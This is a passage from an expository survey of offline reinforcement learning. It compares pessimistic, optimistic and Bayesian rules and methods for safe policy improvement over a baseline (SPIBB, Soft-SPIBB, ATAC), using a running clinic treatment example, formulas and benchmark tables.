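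Upper bounds may not reflect actual performance, so the rules were also compared in simulations. In two of them, with 100 options, the log contained many records of one option and a few of each of the others. Pessimism had the lowest regret both when the common option was the best and when it was the tenth best. In two further simulations, the log contained very few records of the best option in one and of the ten best in the other, and covered the rest evenly. Optimism had the lowest regret in both. With two options and unequal numbers of records, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did better quickly approached one.

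Optimism therefore suits a log that mostly records failures, such as one from a clinic that has tried the bad treatments often and the good ones rarely, while pessimism suits a log produced by people who already choose reasonably well. The simulations with many options also support Buckman and colleagues' view that pessimism is better for most real problems.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

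For learners that can experiment, theorists often look for a rule that comes within a constant factor of the best achievable performance on every problem, after excluding rules that do well on one problem only because they ignore the data. Xiao and colleagues tried the same approach for learning from fixed logs. They kept only rules that are minimax optimal up to a constant, and proved that no rule stays close to the best of these on every problem.

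The proof uses two problems that mirror each other. Suppose two treatments have 100 records each, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. In one problem, treatment A has a true average of 1 and treatment B has a true average of 0. In the other, these values are swapped. Only the difference D between the two observed averages helps tell the problems apart. D has a mean of 1 in one problem and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both.

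A rule that picks A whenever D is positive errs with probability 8 × 10⁻¹³ in either problem. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, implies that no rule can make the larger of its two error probabilities smaller than this. But a rule biased towards A, which picks B only if D is below −0.2, errs with probability 10⁻¹⁷ when A is better. A rule with the opposite bias does equally well when B is better. Both biased rules pass the minimax test, so they set the standard. Every rule therefore does about 70,000 times worse than the standard in at least one of the two problems.

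With more records the ratio grows without bound. (For unequal numbers of records the construction shifts each average in inverse proportion to its records, so that D still contains all the relevant information.)

The difference between the two losses matters less than their ratio suggests, because both are below one part in a trillion here and shrink as records accumulate. The theorem shows that this notion of optimality cannot determine which rule to choose. The preceding table is more useful to a clinic with 20 records, because the losses in it differ by 13 percentage points.

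Xiao and colleagues then propose a standard that does single out pessimism, based on how hard it is to predict the optimal value. For each problem, they consider the smallest error a statistician could achieve in estimating the best option's success rate if told which option was best. They divide a rule's regret by this error. For the pessimistic rule, the ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records. For the other two rules, it can exceed that bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

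In the example, if the current treatment is better, more records of it make its success rate easier to estimate. The other two rules' losses in the last column do not shrink, so their ratios grow. If the rival is better, the pessimistic rule loses 0.136, but its ratio stays modest because the rival's success rate, estimated from 20 cases, is uncertain by about 0.1.

This weighting makes losses count less when they arise because the log contains little information about the best option, as single-policy coverage also does. Weighting problems instead by how well the log covers the inferior options would make the inequality above favour optimism. Xiao and colleagues therefore characterise pessimism as beneficial when the log is informative about the optimal value.

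### Return, regret and a reference policy

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this comparison judges the rules by a goal they were not built for. The pessimistic and optimistic rules adjust estimates of the return, while Xiao and colleagues score them on regret. A method that maximises the worst-case return is by definition the best by that criterion, and the same is true of one that minimises the worst-case regret. On this view, neither goal is better, and a method should be judged by the criterion it optimises.

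Maximizing return and minimizing regret are easy to confuse because they agree when the learner can experiment. In a single known environment, the optimal policy's return is a fixed number, so the policy with the highest return also has the lowest regret. Experiments eventually reveal the environment, but a fixed log can leave several environments M plausible forever. The optimal return differs between them, so the two goals can favor different policies.

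Bhardwaj and colleagues write all the worst-case criteria in one form, where J_M(π) is the return of π in environment M:

choose π to maximise min_M [J_M(π) + ψ(M)]

Setting ψ(M) = 0 gives worst-case return. Subtracting the optimal return in M gives worst-case regret, and subtracting the return of a reference policy gives worst-case return relative to that policy. If the reference is current practice, this is the no-loss criterion. Algorithms based on this criterion can use any reference policy, not only the one that generated the logged data.

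If one of these criteria selects a policy π, no other policy can have a higher return in every plausible environment, because such a policy would have scored higher on the same criterion. So whichever ψ is used, nobody can replace π with a policy that is certain to be better. The same is true of a policy that is optimal in just one plausible environment, including the most optimistic one.

In the two-treatment example, a clinic that already used the rival would also keep it under the no-loss criterion, since the other treatment might be worse by 0.41. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the reference policy defines the learner's objective, so it is more than a setting to tune.

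Their objection is correct about the definitions, but it does not fully answer the challenge. Many of the theorems used to support pessimism give bounds on its regret, so it is reasonable to compare its regret with that of other rules. A clinic whose goal is a high worst-case return can justify the pessimistic rule without those theorems.

An argument about rational preference could justify it instead. Xiao and colleagues point to a result known as *maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. It concerns a decision maker who does not know the probabilities and whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. Under one of these, *certainty independence*, a preference between two options stays the same if both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure outcome. Under another, *uncertainty aversion*, someone who finds two options equally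 good never regards a coin toss between them as worse than either. Anyone who satisfies these axioms and some more standard ones chooses as if they were ranking each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

Someone averse to uncertainty can prefer a coin toss between two bets to either bet alone. Suppose one bet pays 1 if an untried drug works on the next patient, and another pays 1 if it fails. If the drug's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet has a worst-case value of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance of winning whether or not the drug works, so its worst-case value is 1/2. Someone who assigned the drug a 50% chance of working would value both bets and the coin toss equally.

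The axioms don't specify the set of distributions, so a clinic that uses 95% confidence intervals has chosen its set by convention. They do rule out worst-case regret, because they require that the ranking of two treatments not depend on what else is available, and under worst-case regret the untried third drug reversed that ranking. A defender of regret can answer that it is meant to compare a choice with missed opportunities, which matters when, for instance, the clinic will later have to explain why it passed over a better drug.

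### Averaging over what the log leaves open

A Bayesian learner does not look at the worst case at all. It starts from a prior distribution over possible environments, updates it with the log to get a posterior ℙ, and solves

max_π E_{M∼ℙ}[J_M(π)]

Economists call this attitude *ambiguity-neutral* because it gives uncertainty about the environment the same weight as ordinary chance. The aim is to perform well on average over the environments that might be the real one.

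In the two-treatment example, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives the rival an average posterior rate of 16/22, or 0.73, and a roughly 90% chance of being the better treatment, so the clinic should switch. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to 100 earlier cases with a 55% success rate, lowers the rival's average to 0.58 and reverses the choice. With 10,000 cases the prior would hardly matter, but here it determines the choice, and the clinic cannot tell from the log which prior is right.

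*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, published in December 2025, argues that offline learning has relied too heavily on pessimism. Its main point is that a policy may keep learning after deployment. A Bayesian policy can use its recent history to adapt, so it can try an unfamiliar action, observe the result and change course, whereas a sufficiently pessimistic policy never tries the action.

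The paper tests this on a choice between two options, repeated 100 times. The log contains only one of them, which succeeds half the time. Predictions from an ensemble of learned models differ little for the logged option and about ten times as much for the other. With a large enough penalty for these differences, the pessimistic policy always takes the logged option. The Bayesian policy briefly tries the other option and then settles on whichever seems better. Its return is slightly lower than the pessimistic policy's when the unlogged option is worse, and much higher when that option is better.

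A simple version of such a policy shows why the trade is attractive. It tries the new option ten times and stays with it if at least six tries succeed. The policy loses about 3 successes out of 50 if the option's true success rate is 20%, and gains about 29 if the rate is 80%.

### Bayesian concentrability

The same paper is the source of the coverage coefficient that averages over plausible environments. For a plausible model M, let g(M) be its average squared error on the log and f(M) its average squared error where the policy would go if M were true. The worst-case coefficient is the largest ratio f(M)/g(M) over all plausible models. *Bayesian concentrability* takes the averages first:

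C_Bayes(π) = E_{M∼ℙ}[f(M)] / E_{M∼ℙ}[g(M)]

C_Bayes is a weighted average of the ratios f(M)/g(M), with weights proportional to ℙ(M)g(M), so it never exceeds the worst-case coefficient. It can be finite even when the worst-case coefficient is infinite. Suppose one of two models has f = g = 0.01 and a posterior probability of 90%. The other matches the log perfectly but is wrong about an untried action, so g = 0 and f = 0.5. The worst-case coefficient is then infinite, while C_Bayes is 0.059/0.009, or about 6.6.

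More data may not solve the problem even when C_Bayes is finite. If a log a hundred times as large reduces the first model's squared errors to 0.0001, the second model still fits perfectly and keeps its 10%. C_Bayes rises to about 560, which cancels the benefit of the extra records. The average error under the policy stays near 0.05 because the log still contains no records of the untried action.

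The paper also proves that, for at least one log and posterior, the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a stated margin with positive probability. The theorem does not establish how often this happens with real logs.

### What happened without the penalty

To test the idea on larger problems, the paper introduces NEUBAY, an algorithm that trains 100 models of the environment, draws one at random for each simulated run, and trains a policy with memory on these runs.

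Without pessimism, overestimated values become the main danger. NEUBAY limits them by simulating many steps before it relies on an estimated value. After H steps, that estimate has weight γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.95 for 5 steps and 0.08 for 256. NEUBAY stops a simulated run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logged data. Its long runs typically last 64 to 512 steps, while most earlier methods stop within 20.

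The researchers used 33 logs of simulated robots that walk, handle objects or find their way through mazes. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert's.

| Benchmark | Logs | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method that learns a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

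NEUBAY's average is lower on all four benchmarks, and much lower on the mazes. It set a new best score on 7 individual logs, 3 of them by a statistically significant amount. The pattern across logs fits the argument better than the averages do. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 logs from poor policies. On logs from middling policies, it was among the best on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

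Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself gives a cleaner test of pessimism, since nothing else changes. On the 12 D4RL walking logs, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged, at between 79.8 and 80.4, while the heaviest lowered it to 57.4. The penalty helped on some logs and hurt on others. For a one-legged hopping robot whose log came from a mediocre controller, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four solvable mazes, even the smallest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Too little caution therefore does not by itself explain the maze results, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of modelling an ant robot's contacts with the ground and walls.

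The experiments provide less evidence about the value of learning after deployment. A version of NEUBAY without memory, which cannot adapt, scored 75.8 on the D4RL walking logs, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and did slightly better than the full version on the NeoRL walking logs. Memory helped a lot only in the mazes and moderately with the robot hand. Much of the performance on walking robots must therefore come from long simulations and averaging over models.

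NEUBAY's best scores sometimes vary widely between training runs. On one walking log it averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs, while a pessimistic competitor averaged 95.0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The researchers also tuned two settings for each log by trying the policies in the real test environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, but a clinic could not do it without trying the policies on patients.

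The paper recommends NEUBAY for poor or moderately broad logs in settings that allow adaptation after deployment, and suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical. In the clinic, even permitted adaptation has a drawback that the average return does not show. The policy uses only the history of the current run, so if each patient counts as a separate run, it starts with the same posterior every time and may try the unproven drug on each new patient, whatever happened to the others.

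## Guaranteeing that the new policy is no worse than the current one

A clinic's log always covers current practice, though it may not cover the optimal policy. Safe policy improvement methods therefore need good data only where they depart from current practice, and everywhere else they can do what the doctors already do.

### The best improvement that every plausible model allows

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start by estimating the transition probabilities P̂ from the counts in the log. They then keep every model M whose probabilities P are close to the estimates for every state-action pair:

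Σ_s′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ e(s,a), with e(s,a) = √((2/N(s,a)) log(|S||A|2^|S|/δ))

Here N(s,a) is the number of records of the pair, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set of remaining models contains the true process. The method then chooses

π to maximise min_M [J_M(π) − J_M(π_b)]

This is the no-loss criterion from the two-treatment example. The difference J_M(π_b) − J_M(π) is the *baseline regret*, and the method minimizes its worst case.

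The baseline scores 0 in every model, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true process is among the models, the real improvement is at least the score. The new policy is therefore no worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ, and the slack ζ is zero.

The formula compares both policies in the same model. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return is higher than the baseline's best-case return. Suppose a new treatment plan gains 1 point for certain at the first visit, and both plans then continue identically, with an outcome that could be worth anything from −10 to +10. The new plan's worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10, so the common test rejects the new plan. Petrik and colleagues use an example with these numbers to show that the test can reject a policy that is better in every model, here by 1 point.

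Choosing between treatments at random can raise the guaranteed gain. If treatment A gains 1 under the first of two models and 0 under the second, and treatment B gains 0 under the first and 1 under the second, then giving every patient the same treatment guarantees a gain of only 0, while giving each treatment to a random half of the patients guarantees an average gain of 1/2.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the new policy can fall short of the optimal one. This bound is never more than the baseline's shortfall, and it is small if the model is accurate for the states and actions that either the optimal policy or the baseline would visit. The method can therefore come close to the optimal policy when the log covers it, but the safety guarantee does not require that coverage.

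### Why the robust method is rarely used in this form

The worst model for a single return is easy to find, because one can make the worst outcomes as likely as possible in each state separately. It is much harder to find the worst model for the difference between two returns, because making an outcome worse may hurt both policies, and which one it hurts more depends on the rest of the model. Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even when the task is only to score one given policy. A fast general method for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

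The problem becomes easy if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, and the clinic only has to find the policy with the best worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues suggest treating these effects as known, because the log contains many records of the baseline's actions. In their tests, which included trading energy with a battery, this shortcut usually did best when records were few. Optimising in the estimated model sometimes did much worse than the baseline.

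Laroche and colleagues object that the shortcut fails when the baseline takes every action at least occasionally. The shortcut then treats all transitions as known, even those recorded only once or twice, and reduces to plain maximisation.

They also tried the other simplification, which finds the policy with the best worst-case return and applies the common test to it. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, it returned the baseline for every log of fewer than 50,000 trajectories, partly because the error bounds are loose. With δ = 0.05, e(s,a) is above 2 for any state-action pair with 12 or fewer records. Such a bound excludes no probability distribution, because two distributions can differ by at most 2 in this measure.

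### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data and marks the pairs that appear fewer than N times, where the user sets N. The new policy must take the action in each marked pair with exactly the baseline's probability. In each state, the method gives all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. It then recomputes the values in the estimated model and repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. This takes about as long as ordinary planning and involves no search for the worst model.

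Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions, which could be four treatments for patients in the same state:

| Treatment | Estimated value | Doctors' probability | At least N records | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Treatment 4 has the highest estimated value, but that estimate rests on few records, so the new policy gives it as often as the doctors do. The average estimated value still rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Plain maximisation would give everyone treatment 4. The variant in the last column is also allowed to give a rare treatment less often than the doctors do, which raises the average to 3.2, but this variant has no proof of safety.

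In the clinic whose doctors raise the dose for only half of the uncontrolled patients, SPIBB can use a large log to raise it for all of them, which increases the return from 6.24 to 7.03. The doctors never switch drugs, so the log has no records of switching and SPIBB keeps its probability at zero.

### How large N has to be

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π that SPIBB returns satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

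ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)]

V_max is the largest possible return, and Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The first term bounds the error in comparing the two policies, and the bracket is the improvement the estimated model predicts. The bracket is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB may choose.

The model may be badly wrong about marked pairs, so the proof must show that these errors do no damage. It treats an unmarked action, together with any copied actions that follow it, as one long step that ends at the next free choice. The doctors produced the log, so it shows what happens when someone takes the unmarked action and then acts as the doctors do. Every long step therefore has at least N records. The estimated return of any permitted policy is then off by at most half of the first term, so a comparison of two policies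 is off by at most the whole term.

For the clinic just described, with two states, three treatments, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the predicted improvement is 0.79. ζ falls to zero only if the first term is no larger than this, which requires an N of about 3.5 million. By contrast, 100 patients with a raised dose and 100 without would be enough to separate their recovery rates of 50% and 20% with Hoeffding's inequality. Most of the difference arises because the theorem allows every error to affect the largest possible return at every later step.

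On the 25-square grid, no return is higher than 1. With γ = 0.95, reducing the first term to 0.1 requires an N of about 33 million. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values of N between 5 and 20 in their experiments. At N = 20, the first term is 128, so the theorem does not rule out a loss of any size.

Later work has tightened the formula, but the best bound known in 2025 would still require about 13 million records per pair on the grid. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) checked the guarantees of several provably safe methods and found that they become useful only with huge amounts of data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) still calls the required counts prohibitively large. Researchers therefore treat N as a setting to tune. The theorem explains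 why copying the baseline is sensible, but the evidence that a threshold of 10 or 20 is safe comes from simulations.

### The worst runs

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs for each experiment and reported both the overall average and the average over the worst 1% of runs, to show what happens with unlucky logs.

On the grid, the learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best policy has a return of 0.6. Logs contain between 10 and 10,000 trajectories.

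Plain maximisation beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy, because it often learned disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large logs. Even a large log may contain the baseline's rarest moves only once or twice, so the estimates for those moves can be far too high. The policy with the best worst-case return was too cautious, staying in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

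SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses when N was low and the log had only ten trajectories. The unproven variant did better and stayed above the baseline throughout. Laroche and colleagues attribute the variant's advantage to the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions, which means that dropping a rare action usually does little harm.

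When uniformly random moves produced the logs, the variant lost this advantage, and plain maximisation became safe with 100 or more trajectories. Coverage theory would predict this, since choosing moves at random soon yields adequate data on every action.

A second experiment used randomly generated processes with four actions and either 25 or 50 states (the paper gives both numbers). Scores were scaled so that the baseline got 0 and the best policy got 1. When the baseline was 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, only SPIBB and its variant counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues regard a score of −0.5 as still good, which is a lenient standard for safety. Such a score means losing half of the distance between the baseline and the optimum, which here is 5% of the distance between random behaviour and the optimum. They add that their theorem allows for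 such a loss, but with N = 10 it would allow for any loss.

### A budget for uncertain changes

Under SPIBB, a treatment with N − 1 records is frozen and one with N records is completely free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this threshold with a budget ε for every state:

Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Changing the probability of an action uses more of the budget when its error bound e(s,a) is larger. Suppose e is 0.1 for two common treatments and 1 for a rare one, and the budget is 0.11. The new policy can move 55% of patients from one common treatment to the other, or 10% from a common treatment to the rare one. This restriction loosens as records accumulate, unlike the penalties for departing from π_b in many deep-learning methods.

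Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in the random processes, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was very good and the log had fewer than 20 trajectories.

The theory behind it turned out to be weaker. Nadjahi and colleagues prove one guarantee for policies that pass an extra test in every state, but the algorithm's policy is certain to pass only if the algorithm stops after one round of improvement. For the full algorithm, they assume that the average error bound one step later is at most κ times the present one, where κ is less than 1/γ. This assumption easily fails. Suppose a treatment leads equally often to two conditions that patients reach in no other way, and doctors always respond to a given condition in the same way. Each condition then has half as many records as the treatment, so the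 error bound there is √2, or about 1.41, times as large. At γ = 0.9, the assumption requires a factor below about 1.11.

Scholl and colleagues showed in 2022 that the Soft-SPIBB algorithms are not provably safe, contrary to their inventors' claim. They proposed corrected versions, called Adv-Soft-SPIBB, and proved them safe. In their experiments on two benchmarks, however, the best-performing algorithm of the SPIBB family was another modification, which is only a heuristic.

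### When nobody has written down the current policy

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, but doctors don't prescribe from a table of probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace each probability with the share of a state's records that show the action. They prove that the slack then grows by

(2R_max/(1 − γ)) √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′))/(2n))

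where R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of patient histories and δ′ is an additional allowance for error. (The total probability of failure becomes δ + 2δ′.) The formula counts histories and not visits, because visits by the same patient depend on one another. With ten states, four treatments, γ = 0.9 and δ′ = 0.025, about 27,000 histories keep the extra slack to a tenth of the largest return.

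No choice of N removes this term. Simão and colleagues explain that it is necessary because without it one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of doing as well as that policy. One step of their proof looks incomplete. It applies the SPIBB guarantee as if the estimated policy had produced the log, on the grounds that the log is more likely under the estimated policy than under the true one. But they fitted the estimate to that same log, a case the original theorem does not cover.

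They tested the idea in a simulation of a helicopter that must fly to a corner of a square for a final reward between −1 and 10. Position and velocity vary continuously, so the algorithms used neural networks and replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contained. None of the theorems applies to this case. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, note that existing guarantees of safe improvement largely concern problems small enough to represent in a table.

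The baseline scored 2.27 on average. Simão and colleagues trained every method on 1,000 logs of each size. "Low score" is the score that 99% of the runs exceeded.

| Method | Better than baseline, 3,000 records | Average | Low score | Better than baseline, 10,000 records | Average | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 93% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
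| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Penalty on rare actions | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 88% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| No protection | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 8% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

(The estimates in the table come from a neural network that learned to predict the baseline's actions.)

With 10,000 records, the method that penalises rare actions had a higher average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but its low score was 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB. A clinic that will deploy only one policy has good reason to prefer SPIBB despite its lower average.

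With 3,000 records, SPIBB with an estimated baseline failed to beat the true baseline in 42% of runs. The estimated baseline alone scored only 1.47, so most of SPIBB's improvement only made up for errors in the estimate. This loss almost disappears in small problems with exact counts. Across 250,000 random processes, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, although its worst runs were worse when the log was small.

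### Pooling records that share a cause

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduce the data needed by using knowledge about the process. An engineer may know that a robot's wheel slips with the same probability in every room, without knowing what that probability is. The method then pools the records from all rooms to estimate it. In the clinic, if a drug caused a side effect equally often in 40 kinds of patient, with ten records of each, the pooled count would be 400. SPIBB with N = 200 could then change how often each kind of patient receives the drug, whereas without pooling it would have to copy the doctors for all 40.

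Their second technique removes actions before using any data. It requires knowing the rewards and which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. For every state, it computes the highest return the learner can guarantee under the worst possible outcomes and the highest it could reach under the best possible ones. If an action's best-case return is below what the learner can guarantee from that state, no optimal policy uses the action there. In one of their examples, an action leads at best to a state worth −191, while the learner can guarantee 0 by avoiding it.

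Engelen and colleagues compared these techniques with ordinary SPIBB in five simulated environments, using 1,024 random seeds for each. Pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. Removing actions improved data efficiency up to 100-fold in the two environments where it had any effect. A more exact way of finding useless actions was too slow to be practical. On the grid, one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

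Despite this gain, the worst runs in three of the environments produced policies that did worse than the baseline. Pooling made these losses larger because one unlucky estimate now affects many states at once. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect, and pooling still reduced the amount of data needed.

Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the permitted ζ. This offers little reassurance because ζ was about 2,895 in one environment, a simulated taxi. With N = 200 and a discount factor such as 0.95, the formula allows a loss many times larger than the largest possible return. The technique also relies on the shared structure being real. If the drug's side effect is more common in older patients, pooling produces a confident estimate that is wrong for both age groups.

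### What the clinic gives up

SPIBB most often disappoints by returning a policy identical to current practice, which happens when every treatment has fewer than N records in every state. If doctors give a treatment to 1% of the patients in some state, the dataset needs 100N records of that state before SPIBB can recommend the treatment more often than doctors do. Good treatments that doctors rarely try are the most likely source of a large improvement, but they take the longest to reach N records.

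The guarantee also applies only to the average return. If a new policy raises the expected return by 0.5 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 2 for the other 10%, the average improves by 0.25 and the policy meets the guarantee. Nadjahi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the new policy must be at least as good as the current one from every starting state. This would protect the 10% if they could be identified from the records, for example by age. Patients whose differences aren't recorded still share a state, and some of them can do worse under the new policy even if the state's average return rises.

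Finally, a guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline means little if the baseline is poor. In the random processes with a baseline only 10% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, plain maximisation did better than SPIBB on small logs, both on average and in the worst runs. A poor and highly random baseline is easy to beat and tries every action often, so copying it wastes data that would have supported a better choice. Galesloot and colleagues raise the more serious concern that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe to fall back on. If current practice harms patients with a rare condition, the log will contain few records of that condition, and SPIBB will copy the harmful treatment there.

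## Whether one algorithm can give both guarantees

Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound can give results close to the best policy the log covers, but they may be worse than current practice if the penalty is badly set. SPIBB protects current practice but has no comparable guarantee of near-optimality. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) try to get both guarantees by being pessimistic about the difference J(π) − J(π_b) instead of J(π). They call this *relative pessimism*, and the usual kind *absolute pessimism*. Petrik and colleagues had already maximised the worst case of this difference on small problems, taking the worst case over models. The new method, ATAC, takes it over value functions instead.

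### The worst value function for a comparison

Write f(s,π) for the average of f(s,a) over the actions that π takes in state s. If the log follows π_b, then

J(π) − J(π_b) = E_μ[Q^π(s,π) − Q^π(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

The proof averages two quantities over the log. By the Bellman equation, the average of Q^π(s,a) − γQ^π(s′,π) is the mean logged reward, (1 − γ)J(π_b). In the average of Q^π(s,π) − γQ^π(s′,π), all terms cancel except the one for the initial state, which leaves (1 − γ)J(π). Subtracting the first average from the second gives the formula.

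In the clinic, the doctors raise the dose for half of the uncontrolled patients, and π raises it for all of them. In the uncontrolled state, Q^π is 7.03 for raising the dose and 6.61 for leaving treatment unchanged, so π gains 0.21 on average over the doctors' policy. That state makes up 37.6% of the log. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.376 gives 0.079, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.79, which matches the difference between the returns of 7.03 and 6.24.

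Since nobody knows Q^π, ATAC puts a candidate function f in its place. It uses two quantities, the estimated advantage of π over the baseline and the average squared Bellman error of f for π:

L(π,f) = E_μ[f(s,π) − f(s,a)]

B(π,f) = E_μ[b(s,a)²]

For each policy π, a *critic* picks the function f^π in F that minimises L(π,f) + βB(π,f). This favours value functions that give π a low value relative to the baseline but still roughly fit the logged data. The *actor* then picks the policy π̂ in a class Π that maximises L(π,f^π). A larger β ties the critic more closely to the data and makes the method less pessimistic.

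### Why improvement holds for every β

Suppose for now that the log is unlimited and F contains Q^π for every policy in Π. Then for any β ≥ 0,

L(π,f^π) ≤ L(π,f^π) + βB(π,f^π) ≤ L(π,Q^π) + βB(π,Q^π) = (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b))

The first step holds because a squared error is never negative, the second because f^π minimises the sum, and the last because Q^π has no Bellman error. The actor therefore maximises a lower bound on the true improvement, up to the factor 1 − γ.

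For the baseline π_b, L(π_b,f) is zero for every f because the logged actions follow π_b. If Π contains π_b, the policy the actor chooses scores at least zero, so J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b).

Absolute pessimism also maximises a valid lower bound for every β, but that bound may be far below the baseline's true return, so the algorithm can choose a worse policy that has a tighter bound. At β = 0, the critic does not use the data and assigns every policy the lowest return that F allows, which makes the ranking meaningless. ATAC does not use rewards at β = 0 either, but if F is rich enough, its safest choice is to copy the doctors, so the guarantee for small β holds but is modest.

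A single decision shows how β works. Suppose 90% of patients received treatment A, which succeeds in 60% of cases, and 10% received B, which succeeds in 75%. If F contains every function between 0 and 1, the critic's choice is

f(a) = r(a) − (π(a)/π_b(a) − 1)/(2β)

where r(a) is the success rate. This is the correction that conservative Q-learning makes, with α = 1/(2β). Moving a share x of all patients from A to B then scores 0.15x − 5.56x²/β, which is highest at x = 0.0135β. At β = 10 the new policy gives B to 23.5% of patients, and from β = 67 it gives B to everyone. Every setting above zero improves on current practice.

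A large β is dangerous when the log is finite. If B really succeeds in only 45% of cases but the log shows 75% by chance, the formula still moves the same patients to B. The clinic then loses 2 percentage points at β = 10 and 13.5 points at β = 67 and above.

### What each promise costs

For n records, Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J(π_b) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(ℓ/n) + βV_maxℓ′/((1 − γ)n)

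where ℓ = log(|F||Π|/δ) and ℓ′ = V_maxℓ. (A further term covers imperfect optimisation.) The slack vanishes as the log grows, provided that β grows more slowly than n.

Near-optimality costs more, and an exact identity shows why. Let π be any comparison policy, f the critic's function for π̂, and b its Bellman error. Then (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π̂)) equals

E_μ[b] − E_{d^π}[b] + E_{d^π}[f(s,π) − f(s,π̂)] + L(π̂,f) − L(π̂,Q^π̂)

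The third term is small if the actor optimises well, and the critic's pessimism keeps the sum of the last two from being large and positive. That leaves the difference between the critic's average Bellman error on the logged data and its average under d^π, the distribution of states and actions that π would visit. If π is the baseline, the two averages cancel, so improving on the baseline does not require an accurate critic. For any other policy, the critic's errors must be small under d^π, which again requires coverage and completeness.

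| | Improvement on the baseline | Near-optimality |
|---|---|---|
| F | contains Q^π for every policy in Π | the same, and is complete |
| Π | contains the baseline | contains the optimal policy |
| Log | comes from the baseline | also covers the optimal policy |
| β | grows more slowly than n | of order n^(2/3) |
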